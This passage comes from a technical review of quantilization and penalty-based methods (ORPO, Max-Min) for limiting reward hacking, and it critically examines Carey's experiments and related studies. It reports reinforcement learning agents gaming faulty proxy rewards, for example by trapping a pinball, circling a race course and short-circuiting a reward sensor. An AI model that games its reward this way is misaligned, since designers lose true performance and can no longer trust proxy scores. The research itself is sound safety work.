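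The result also depends on the opponent having no limits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead assumes that the designer knows how strongly the true reward correlates with the proxy under a reference policy, which takes the place of the base distribution. The opponent can choose any true reward with that correlation and with a fixed average and spread. Hidden merit and hidden losses are both possible, but the fixed spread limits their size wherever the reference policy goes. The worst case is again arbitrarily bad in situations that policy never reaches.

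Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the worst case, which can be applied to the four behaviours. Because of the exploit, the correlation between proxy and true reward among the demonstrators is only about 0.03. With this correlation and the average and spread of the true reward, the formula gives a guaranteed true reward of about 1.60 for the 0.5-quantilizer. This is again worse than the imitator's 2.94, but the quantilizer's worst case now has a limit.

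### Why an imitation bonus doesn't give the same guarantee

A seemingly simpler way to combine the two sources of information is to train an agent on the proxy reward plus a bonus for acting like the demonstrators. Carey writes that all the published methods he knew of for combining reinforcement learning with imitation were variations on such a weighted sum. He objects that an agent that picks the single action with the highest sum can lose an unlimited amount of true reward.

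Suppose that the agent in the example picks the behaviour with the highest value of

U(a) + w log D(a),

where w is the weight on imitation and log is the natural logarithm. If w is below about 1.63, the agent chooses the exploit every time. At a slightly higher weight, it switches to the ordinary behaviour every time and has a true reward of 4. That is marginally more than the 0.5-quantilizer earns, but the guarantee is only 4 − 0.3/0.40 = 3.25.

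An agent that settles on a single action guarantees much less when there are many ways to do the same thing. If the ordinary behaviour had 1,000 equally common variants, each would have a base probability of 0.0004. An agent that settled on one would take it 2,500 times as often as the demonstrators do and would guarantee only 4 − 750 = −746. The 0.5-quantilizer would use all 1,000 variants and still guarantee 3.88. With a continuous range of actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, each exact action typically has a base probability of zero, so the loss from settling on one has no limit.

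#### Penalties that keep the agent from settling

Not every method that rewards imitation settles on one action. Developers of language models often penalize a model during reinforcement learning for its KL divergence from the original model, the same kind of penalty as in Goldilocks' Law. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that plain reward maximization puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, or divides it among several if they tie, even when the reward is correct. With the penalty, the best policy has probabilities proportional to

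D(a) × exp(U(a)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes a bonus for actions that are likely under D, but it also discourages the agent from making any action too likely itself. The second effect is what keeps the policy spread out.

Such an agent still has no fixed limit on its density ratio, because the exponential factor keeps growing with the proxy reward. With β = 10, it takes the exploit in the example about 2 percent of the time, the same as the 0.5-quantilizer. If the exploit's proxy reward were 100 instead of 10, the agent would take it over 99 percent of the time, while the quantilizer would still take it 2 percent of the time. Even with the original proxy rewards, no value of β gives an expected true reward noticeably above the imitator's 2.94.

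Keeping the KL divergence small doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an agent raises the probability of some behaviour from one in a million to one in a thousand and otherwise acts like the demonstrators. Its divergence from them is only about 0.006, compared with about 0.69 for the 0.5-quantilizer. Yet the agent could multiply the demonstrators' hidden loss by 1,000, while the quantilizer could at most double it. KL divergence is an average, so a large change to a rare behaviour has little effect on it.

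*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, which means roughly that extreme errors are not very rare, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy, but no higher true reward. A KL penalty therefore can't guarantee an improvement in true reward when errors are heavy-tailed. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly appeared to be light-tailed, so the result doesn't show that this failure is usual.

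### Which limits are realistic?

In *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that a lower limit on the implicit reward is generally unrealistic, because the actions of people and AI systems can cause astronomical harm. For a fully general, autonomous agent, he thinks it is appropriate to assume no limit in either direction, since its actions could have complex and far-reaching effects. Imitation would then be the only safe choice in theory. He notes the drawback that systems that imitate human reasoning could think faster than people but not in fundamentally better ways.

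Side effects are a problem for quantilizers even when they cancel out on average. Suppose half of what people do has unforeseen benefits worth 1,000 and the other half has unforeseen harms of the same size. The demonstrators' average implicit reward is 0, so k can be 0. In the worst case, a 0.5-quantilizer keeps only the harmful half and loses 1,000.

An upper limit is more plausible when the proxy includes all of an action's benefits and omits only possible harms. Taylor's stock-trading agent may meet this condition, and Video Pinball-RR meets it by design. If the penalty weight λ were 300,000 and the ball spent 0.1 percent of the demonstrators' time between the bumpers, k would be 300, and an ideal 0.1-quantilizer would lose at most 3,000 points to the trick. Hopper-RR's design provides no such limit.

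*When to use quantilization* lists further requirements for a task to suit a quantilizer. Outperforming a human demonstrator by a modest factor must be enough. The designer must have put everything important into either the proxy or the demonstrations, and the agent must not make rare, unnoticed benefits less frequent. The proxy reward must also rise steeply enough among the demonstrations to justify departing from imitation. Carey left open whether any realistic and important task meets all these requirements, and wrote that finding out would mainly take experiments.

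## Which agent earned the most true reward when the three were tested side by side?

The imitator earned the most true reward in two of Carey's three environments, Mountain Car-RR and Video Pinball-RR, and a quantilizer earned the most in Hopper-RR. The plain reinforcement learner earned less than the quantilizers in all three. The results support using demonstrations when the reward is faulty, but are mixed on whether to rank them by that reward.

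### How Carey ran the experiment

In each environment, Carey trained a plain reinforcement learner on the proxy reward, an imitator on all the human demonstrations, and four quantilizers on the top 50, 25, 10 and 1 percent of the demonstrations. He then compared the true reward each agent earned.

| | Mountain Car-RR | Hopper-RR | Video Pinball-RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 901 | 3,835 | 380 |
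| Players | The author | The author and a student volunteer | Members of the public |
| Plain reinforcement learner | SARSA | PPO | Rainbow |
| Its reported training | 200 episodes | 2,048 steps | 50 million frames |
| Training of each cloned agent | 200 iterations | 200 iterations | 10,000 steps of 512 examples |

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common reinforcement learning method that improves a policy through a series of small, restricted changes. SARSA's 200 episodes amount to at most 40,000 time steps. Rainbow's 50 million frames gave it far more experience, about 230 hours of play at 60 frames per second. The human recordings of the same game last about 11 hours, an estimate based on a frame count in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki, 2020), which appears to use the same 380 episodes.

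Carey reports 1,462 Hopper runs of his own and 2,273 by the volunteer, which add up to 3,735 instead of 3,835. He says collecting them took around four hours in total. That averages about four seconds per run, or six if the four hours cover only the volunteer's runs, so many of the runs probably ended in an early fall.

The code is on GitHub, with instructions for people who want to record their own runs. The player's goal in these instructions is to go as far right as possible in Hopper and to reach the flag in Mountain Car. If the original players had the same goals, they were pursuing something close to the true reward rather than the proxy.

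Carey's description of his methods gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, which would exclude the two most selective quantilizers in his results chart. The chart is probably right, because his discussion depends on the result for q = 0.01 and the example command on GitHub lists the same q values as the chart.

He trained each cloned agent with five random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. He used the same demonstrations every time, so the five runs don't measure how much the results would change with a new set of recordings.

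### Results by environment

Carey shows the scores in a chart and describes the differences in words, without giving averages in the text. His findings were as follows.

| Environment | Quantilizers' true reward against the plain reinforcement learner | Quantilizers' true reward against the imitator | Quantilizers' proxy reward as q falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | Higher | Somewhat lower | Rises |
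| Hopper-RR | Higher | Substantially higher with q = 0.01, no substantial gain with larger q | Rises |
| Video Pinball-RR | Higher | Somewhat lower | No clear trend |

All three plain reinforcement learners gamed their specifications, earning a high proxy reward but a low true reward. Carey notes that the quantilizers had no theoretical guarantee of beating them.

Most of the quantilizers' advantage over these agents seems to come from imitation rather than ranking. In Mountain Car-RR and Video Pinball-RR, the imitator did better than the quantilizers, so it must have beaten the plain reinforcement learner too. In Hopper-RR, the less selective quantilizers beat PPO without doing much better than the imitator, so the imitator probably beat PPO as well. A designer could have avoided the gaming by ignoring the proxy reward and imitating all the demonstrators.

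The proxy reward would also have been a poor guide to choosing q. It rose as q fell in both Mountain Car-RR and Hopper-RR, so a designer who saw only this reward would have picked q = 0.01 in both. That was the best choice in Hopper-RR, but in Mountain Car-RR it was worse than not ranking the demonstrations.

### Claims that go beyond the results

Carey writes in his abstract that "quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks". His results support this if the baselines are the plain reinforcement learners. But he also calls the imitator a baseline, and it did better than the quantilizers in two of the three tasks. The comparison with the imitator is arguably more important, because it shows whether the proxy reward adds anything to the demonstrations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends behaviour cloning as the first baseline in any study of learning from recorded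 data.

The description of the code on GitHub makes the stronger claim that the quantilizing agent earned a higher true reward than both imitation and a regular reinforcement learner "on all the environments". The results section contradicts this for Mountain Car-RR and Video Pinball-RR, and in Hopper-RR it reports a substantial gain over imitation for only one of the four quantilizers.

The sentence also appears word for word in a summary by Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*. She co-organized the workshop that accepted the paper. Her summary is not independent confirmation, because one text was evidently copied from the other, or both from a third.

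The claim that quantilizers beat imitation everywhere might come from an earlier draft of the paper with better results for quantilizers, but this is speculation. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code repository to 3 April 2019 and lists a link from it to a separately hosted copy of the paper. Neither GitHub's description nor Krakovna's summary gives any figures. The published results section is the most detailed account, and it doesn't support the claim.

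The code could help resolve the matter because it includes commands to train the agents, test them and plot both rewards. It can plot either the mean or the median across seeds, and Carey doesn't state which he used. With only five seeds, one failed training run could change the mean a lot but the median only slightly.

### Does cloning the best episodes work when the reward is correct?

A quantilizer can improve on imitation only if copying high-scoring demonstrations produces a high-scoring agent. Several studies have tested this, using a correct reward both to rank the demonstrations and to evaluate the agent. They show how much filtering demonstrations can achieve when the ranking is accurate, but not whether it prevents gaming.

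In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) trained agents to imitate either all the recordings or only the top 10 percent for three simulated robots, including Hopper. Each robot had three sets of recordings of different quality, all made by reinforcement learning agents. On the paper's scale, a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

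| Source of the recordings | Hopper, all | Hopper, top 10% | Three robots' average, all | Three robots' average, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A partly trained agent | 64.4 | 61.1 | 53.9 | 60.8 |
| An agent's training up to that level | 16.2 | 93.5 | 14.6 | 69.4 |
| A partly trained agent and an expert | 62.2 | 111.5 | 47.7 | 104.6 |

Across all nine sets, filtering doubled the average score from 38.7 to 78.2. The gains were largest where the recordings mixed good and bad runs. In Hopper, when all the recordings came from one partly trained agent, filtering made little difference. The score fell from 64.4 to 61.1, well within the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 5.6 and 10.1).

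Omori and colleagues found a similar gain in two robot-arm tasks when they kept only the successful recordings, which made up less than a fifth of the data. Filtering raised the success rate from 46 to 94 percent for lifting a cube and from 45 to 84 percent for moving a can.

The results for video games are more uneven. In Q*bert, Kanervisto and colleagues found that cloning all 1,136 human episodes produced an agent barely better than random play, while cloning the top 57 produced one that scored over 20 percent of the human level, on a scale where random play is zero. Cloning only the top one, two or three episodes gave a much lower score. In Ms. Pac-Man, cloning the best two episodes instead of all 667 lowered the score from 774 to 515, which is still respectable for an agent that learned from about 1 percent as much data.

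Filtering may also do little for a learner that is failing for some other reason. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) reports that removing poor recordings improved three methods in three of four tasks. These methods aren't pure imitation, because they also learn from the rewards in the recordings. One of them performed extremely badly in Hopper without filtering, and filtering brought it no statistically significant gain there.

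These experiments show that the quantilizer's method can produce large gains, so Carey's result in Hopper-RR is plausible. They also suggest that the gain depends on having recordings of varied quality, a reward that identifies the good ones, and enough good ones to learn from.

### Why did the quantilizer win only in Hopper-RR?

In theory, quantilization should have done best in Video Pinball-RR, the only environment where the implicit reward has a designed upper limit. Carey notes that his results were the opposite, and attributes quantilization's success in Hopper-RR to the higher true reward of the selected runs. The rest of the explanation is largely conjecture.

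The number of demonstrations left after filtering doesn't explain the pattern alone.

| Environment | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | 901 | 450 | 225 | 90 | 9 |
| Hopper-RR | 3,835 | 1,918 | 959 | 384 | 38 |
| Video Pinball-RR | 380 | 190 | 95 | 38 | 4 |

The successful quantilizer in Hopper-RR learned from about 38 episodes. The 0.1-quantilizer in Video Pinball-RR learned from just as many but did worse than imitation. That many episodes may be enough for one task but not for another, so the difference in results has to come from the tasks.

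#### Hopper-RR

Carey found that forward lean correlated with a higher true reward among the human players, who were trying to hop. A quantilizer should do well in this situation, because the proxy indicates skill among the demonstrators and they rarely use the exploit.

The human runs probably also varied widely in quality. If most lasted only a few seconds, the imitator learned largely from people who were about to fall over. Selecting the best 1 percent would then help for the same reason that it helped Omori and colleagues to filter recordings from an agent's whole training history.

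It is harder to explain why only q = 0.01 produced a substantial gain. Suppose lean and true reward were both normally distributed among the demonstrations, and true reward rose linearly with lean. The top 10 percent of runs by lean would then have about two thirds of the top 1 percent's advantage in true reward over the average run, and the top half would have about 30 percent of it. If cloning preserved these differences, the 0.1-quantilizer should have clearly beaten the imitator.

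One possible reason is that the relationship is steeper at the top, because a robot that learns to keep its balance can go on collecting true reward for hundreds of steps. Another is that 38 similar runs are easier to copy. Carey's Hopper agents averaged the forces they predicted, so opposing habits among the players would partly cancel out, and a small group of runs in a consistent style would conflict less. Part of the gain would then come from a weakness in the cloning method rather than from the proxy reward.

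Some evidence suggests that a player's style affects how well a clone performs. Kanervisto and colleagues recorded three people playing a scenario of the game Doom in which the player collects health packs. All three got the highest possible score in every game, but the agents that cloned them averaged between 4 and 11, depending on the player. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes newer cloning methods that can represent several distinct choices instead of averaging them, or that predict short sequences of actions to reduce the build-up of errors. Repeating the Hopper experiment with such a method would show whether the quantilizer's advantage remains.

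#### Mountain Car-RR

In Mountain Car-RR, the quantilizers' proxy reward rose as q fell, but their true reward was somewhat lower than the imitator's. Poor cloning would not normally produce this combination, because an agent that failed to build up enough speed would stay in the valley and earn less of both rewards.

A more likely explanation is that the ranking favoured drivers who lingered on the right-hand hill before reaching the flag. Suppose one driver reaches the flag in 120 steps at an average position of −0.4, while another spends 100 steps at the same average position and then 50 steps on the right-hand hill at an average of 0.2. The second driver has a higher proxy reward than the first (−30 versus −48) but a lower true reward (−150 versus −120). A quantilizer that copied the second driver would be gaming the specification mildly, even though both drivers were trying to reach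 the flag.

Ranking the runs may also have offered little benefit. Carey played all 901 himself, and one person's runs at a simple task probably vary less in quality than those of a mixed group. His best runs may have been only slightly faster than his average, so even a small tendency to select runs in which he lingered could outweigh the benefit.

#### Video Pinball-RR

The cloned agents in Video Pinball-RR may have been unable to play. Kanervisto and colleagues cloned human play in the original game with a similar type of network. Their agent trained on the top 5 percent of episodes averaged 21,715, compared with 34,880 for the players it copied and 22,622 for an agent that chose its actions at random. Their agents trained on more episodes did no better.

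The game is much harder to learn from recordings than the other two. The network has to interpret images of the screen, and an average human episode lasts about 6,200 frames. Carey's agents chose an action once every four frames, so an episode of that length would require about 1,500 decisions in a row, compared with at most 200 in Mountain Car and 1,000 in Hopper. Small copying errors therefore have more time to accumulate, and the best human episodes are even longer.

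An experiment by Kurin and colleagues suggests that filtering helps up to a point in this game. They used an earlier batch of 211 episodes and a method that learns from the rewards as well as the players' actions.

| Episodes used | Approximate number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 211 | 8,823 |
| Top 50% | 106 | 11,216 |
| Top 25% | 53 | 24,351 |
| Top 5% | 11 | 17,775 |

The score rose until about 53 episodes remained, then fell when the agent had only about 11. We would expect this if better examples raise the score but the agent also needs enough of them. Even the best of these agents scored below random play, which averaged 30,368 in the tests.

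Luck also makes the ranking less reliable. Kurin and colleagues report a standard error of 3,724 for random play over 100 games, which implies a standard deviation of about 37,000 for individual scores, more than the average score. Human scores may vary differently, but a single high score in Video Pinball is weak evidence of skill. The top 1 percent in Carey's experiment contained only about four episodes, which could easily have been the four luckiest.

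Those four episodes may also have been too few for the amount of training. Carey gave each cloned agent the same 10,000 training steps. If the top four episodes were about as long as the rest of the top 5 percent, the most selective quantilizer trained on each recorded moment about 50 times as often as the imitator did. It may have memorized particular sequences of screens instead of learning to respond to new ones.

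These results are consistent with the theory. The guarantee limits how much true reward an ideal quantilizer can lose to the bumper trick, but it doesn't ensure a high score. The trained agents also didn't show the steep rise in proxy reward that *When to use quantilization* requires for beating imitation.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

With five runs per agent, a standard significance test would distinguish two agents only if their average scores differed by at least about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs. Carey reports no significance tests, so his finding that the quantilizers did "somewhat worse" than imitation in two environments could be at least partly due to chance.

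There were four quantilizers in each environment and only one imitator, so if all five agents were equally good, a quantilizer would come first 80 percent of the time. The imitator would come first in at least two of the three environments only about 10 percent of the time. This rough calculation makes the imitator's two wins slightly more impressive and the quantilizer's single win slightly less so.

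Carey reports training PPO for 2,048 steps, which in Hopper is about two full-length episodes and hardly enough to learn anything. He may have reported the length of one round of updates, since the standard PPO settings for simulated robots use 2,048 steps per round and around a million in total. If 2,048 was the total, the robot may have fallen over because it was almost untrained, and its high proxy reward would be weak evidence of gaming. Carey checked that SARSA could learn Mountain Car from the true reward, but he reports no such check for PPO in Hopper-RR.

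The comparison with Rainbow depends on the size of the penalty for trapping the ball, which isn't stated. With a small enough penalty, Rainbow would have the highest true reward of all the agents. The result shows that Rainbow trapped the ball, but not that the cloned agents played pinball well.

Carey's role as a demonstrator also limits how far the results apply to practical use. As the designer, he already knew the intended aim, whereas demonstrators in a real application might misunderstand it or have their own reasons to pursue the proxy. He gives no indication that he adjusted his play to suit the experiment, but independent players would have provided a better test.

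Two more agents would have made the results easier to interpret. One, cloning a random 1 percent of the demonstrations, would show how much performance suffers from having less data alone. The other, cloning the top 1 percent by true reward, would show how much a perfect ranking could gain. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a quantilizer did worse than imitation because the proxy selected the wrong runs or because the quantilizer had too few runs to learn from.

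The experiment doesn't test the theoretical limit on hidden losses directly, either. In Video Pinball-RR, Carey could have measured how often the human players trapped the ball and checked whether a 0.1-quantilizer did so at most ten times as often. His chart includes the implicit loss, but he doesn't compare it with the limit in his discussion.

He also didn't train any agent that combines reinforcement learning with demonstrations. His theoretical objection to such methods concerns only the worst case, and the quantilizers also lacked a useful guarantee in two of his environments. A reinforcement learner that started from the cloned policy and was penalized for moving away from it might have done better or worse than the quantilizers in any of the three tasks.

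## Do other reinforcement learning experiments agree?

In other experiments, as in Carey's, a plain reinforcement learner earns little true reward when its proxy has an exploit. Agents that seek proxy reward while staying close to a trusted policy do better in these experiments than in his, although some of the best results depend on settings that the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. None of the experiments tests a quantilizer made from human demonstrations, so they are only indirect evidence about his comparison.

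### Choosing at random among high-reward states

Two years before Carey's study, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) tested a quantilizing agent that needs no human demonstrations. The paper describes a faulty reward as a set of corrupt states, in which the observed reward differs from the true one. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

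If any state could be corrupt in any way, no agent could do well in general. For every environment, there would be another with the same observed rewards but with high and low true rewards swapped, and the agent couldn't tell which one it was in. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most m of the N states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay in it, and that high rewards are common. By common they mean that, on a scale from 0 to 1, at least half of the states have a reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

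Even under these assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can settle in a corrupt state where the true reward is close to zero. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do the same, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt.

The quantilizing agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. By assumption, there are at least (1 − δ)N such states. At most m of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those have a true reward of 0. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

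δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

The guarantee is highest when δ = 1 − √(m/N), where it equals (1 − √(m/N))². The agent is then guaranteed an average true reward of about 0.94 if one state in 1,000 is corrupt, and 0.64 if one in 25 is.

#### The gridworld results

Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles have a reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles have 0.1. The plain reinforcement learners use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. One version nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate, and the "softmax" version takes actions with higher estimates more often. The table gives average true rewards over 100 runs. The last two columns are calculated from the rewards above, for an agent that follows the definition exactly and for one that stays on a random tile.

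| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | By the definition | Random tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.22 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent earned far more true reward than Q-learning, and about as much as we would expect. Its results varied widely between runs because it commits to one tile in each run and earns either 0.9 or nothing.

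In the experiment with one goal tile, all three values of δ lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the agent should select the same two tiles and behave the same way with each. But the true reward fell from 0.38 to 0.05 as δ rose. The agent must have differed from the definition in some way that Everitt and colleagues don't explain.

Most tiles in the grid have a reward of 0.1, which also violates the assumption that high rewards are common. The guarantee of 0.64 therefore doesn't apply, and the agent fell short of it when there were only one or two goal tiles.

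#### What takes the place of the demonstrators

This agent's base distribution is uniform over states. The agent is safe if corrupt states are rare among high-reward states, whereas Carey's quantilizer is safe if exploits are rare among what people do. A uniform distribution requires no data collection, but it contains no knowledge of the task. In Hopper-RR, most randomly generated runs with a high forward lean would probably be falls.

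What the agent randomizes over also matters. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that picks an action at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that picks between the two states at random ends up there half the time. Picking a whole policy at random has the same problem as picking an action, because many policies may collect their reward from one corrupt state.

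Everitt and colleagues therefore define a more general agent. It groups states into sets, each of which supplies the reward for a different policy, and chooses policies with larger sets more often. A policy that collects reward in many states is less likely to depend on a fault in one of them. The agent would have to evaluate every policy, which is impractical, and they offer it only as theory.

They also speculate that in CoastRunners, a quantilizing agent could give up the extra 20 percent that circling earns and choose from a large range of winning policies. This would work only if those policies greatly outnumbered the ones that circle.

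### Penalizing departures from a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind. Among human drivers, for example, a higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. This no longer holds once an agent learns to block the ramp, as in the traffic task of Pan and colleagues.

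To make this precise, they choose a reference policy, such as a standard model of human driving, and calculate the correlation, r, between the proxy and true rewards across the situation-action pairs that arise under it. The proxy qualifies if r is positive. Reward hacking means that an agent optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is narrower than the definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which any loss of true reward between two policies was enough. Under the narrower definition, an agent that earns much less true reward than it could is not reward hacking if it still earns more than the reference policy.

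Laidlaw and colleagues prove that an agent can avoid hacking if it gains proxy reward without moving too far from the reference policy. They compare occupancy measures, which give the share of time a policy spends in each pair of situation and action, with later time steps counting for less. For each pair, the density ratio is the agent's share divided by the reference policy's share. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (density ratio − 1)² over the reference policy's behaviour. If G is the agent's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, its gain in true reward is at least

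(G − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r,

where each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Suppose r = 0.8 and G = 0.9. If χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² = 4, the formula gives −0.375, and the agent may be worse than the reference policy. The result doesn't cover an agent that does things the reference policy never does.

This leads to a training objective, which is to maximize

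(expected proxy reward) − λ√χ²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The theory recommends a λ equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a more reliable proxy needs a weaker penalty.

#### How this resembles quantilizing

Both methods use the proxy to improve on trusted behaviour while limiting how far the agent can depart from that behaviour. If an exact q-quantilizer selected among the reference policy's situation-action pairs, its χ² divergence from that policy would be 1/q − 1, which is 1 for q = 0.5 and 99 for q = 0.01.

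The penalty only discourages departures, whereas a quantilizer caps them. The earlier agent, which raises the probability of some behaviour from one in a million to one in a thousand, has a χ² of about 1. This is the same as for the 0.5-quantilizer, although the agent's density ratio for that behaviour is 1,000 instead of 2. The KL divergence between the two policies was only 0.006, so χ² is much more sensitive to the change, but a χ² penalty still allows it if the proxy reward is high enough.

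The two guarantees also require the designer to know different things. A quantilizer's designer needs upper limits on the demonstrators' average hidden loss and on the hidden merit of any action. With the penalty, the designer needs to know the correlation between the two rewards, and the spread of the true reward then limits how bad rare behaviour can be.

Finally, the penalized agent learns by trial and error, so it can practise and correct its mistakes. Carey's quantilizer learns only from recordings.

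#### Why penalize occupancy instead of actions?

The usual KL penalty on language models compares the probabilities of individual actions. In a long task, small differences in these probabilities can add up. Suppose a reference driver has a 0.01 percent chance of stopping for good at each step, and a trained driver has a 1 percent chance. Their action probabilities are nearly the same, but after 300 steps about 3 percent of the reference drivers have stopped, compared with 95 percent of the trained ones. An occupancy penalty counts all the time the stopped drivers spend standing still.

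Occupancy is harder to measure, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's. They use its output to estimate the density ratio, then subtract a penalty that grows with this ratio from the reward at each step. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

#### Results in four environments

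Three of the test environments are the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks that Pan and colleagues used. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage that restrictions cause, and the glucose proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. In a fourth environment, a grid world that Leike and colleagues designed, a robot waters tomatoes but gets extra observed reward for standing at a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. In a fifth, a language model answers prompts, and the occupancy and action penalties are equivalent.

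The table gives each method's median true reward over five training runs, at the penalty strength that worked best for that method. Higher is better, so −1.15 beats −2.28.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action penalty (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
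| Action penalty (χ²) | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy penalty (KL) | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Occupancy penalty (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In every task, the agent with no penalty did much worse than the reference policy, while the agent with the χ² occupancy penalty did better than the reference policy. The penalized agent achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task.

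The action penalties also prevented the collapse, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks the resulting policies scored little better than the reference policy. In the traffic task, the action penalties worked nearly as well as the occupancy penalties.

Laidlaw and colleagues write that occupancy penalties consistently do better than action penalties. This is true of the penalties in the table, which count both situations and actions, but not always of the ones they tried that count situations alone. The χ² version of these scored −2.18 in the traffic task, well below the action penalties. In the pandemic task it scored −10.68, better than any agent in the table except the one trained on the true reward.

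A bigger reservation is that the table shows each method at whichever of several penalty strengths gave the highest true reward. A designer who could measure true reward that way would have less need for a proxy. True reward held up over a wider range of strengths with occupancy and χ² penalties than with action penalties, so a designer who has to guess the strength is less likely to choose a bad one with those two.

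### Training against the worst compatible reward

Liu and colleagues use robust optimization to try to remove the dependence on a single proxy. They train their "Max-Min" agent to maximize its worst-case true reward, given the assumed correlation between the proxy and true rewards. Its objective is close to ORPO's, but it weights the penalty differently and subtracts the square of the agent's proxy gain from χ².

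Liu and colleagues also found that the discriminator in the original ORPO received too little training, so the agent sometimes visited situations that the reference policy never visits, where the worst-case reward has no lower limit. They therefore retrained ORPO with a better discriminator as an additional comparison. The table gives average true rewards.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
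|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 |
| ORPO, better discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 |
| Max-Min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 |

Max-Min did better than the reference policy in all four environments. ORPO had the highest true reward in traffic and tomatoes but fell below the reference policy in the pandemic task, contrary to the original result. With a better discriminator, ORPO no longer fell below the reference policy there, but its true reward dropped somewhat in traffic and tomatoes.

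The gains in the worst case are much larger. Liu and colleagues measure worst-case reward in standard deviations from the reference policy's reward, so the reference policy scores 0. ORPO's worst case was about −19,600 in the traffic task and −5.3 million in the pandemic task, while Max-Min's was −268 and −63. Max-Min improved the worst case from −27.5 to −1.7 in the glucose task, but only from −1.51 to −1.37 in the tomato task. These calculations leave out situations that the reference policy never visits.

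All of Max-Min's worst cases are negative, so by this measure a cautious designer should prefer the reference policy. An exact solution could not score below 0, because copying the reference policy is one of the options, so the negative figures reflect imperfect training or estimation. In another version, the designer names the features that the true reward may depend on, such as speed and the distance between cars, and the worst case covers only weighted sums of them. This version's worst case was positive, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, but fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the true reward included a feature missing from the proxy.

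#### Sensitivity to the assumed correlation

Designers usually don't know r. Liu and colleagues trained agents with both methods at nine assumed values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, and set ORPO's penalty using its own formula. The table shows how many of each method's nine agents earned more true reward than the reference policy.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 7 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
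| Max-Min | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

With either method, fewer than half of the agents improved on the reference policy. ORPO's tomato result is especially odd because all nine agents scored below 1, although a strong penalty should have kept them near the reference policy's 5.96. Training or estimation may have failed. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to ORPO, because the formula produces a much narrower range of penalties than Laidlaw and colleagues searched.

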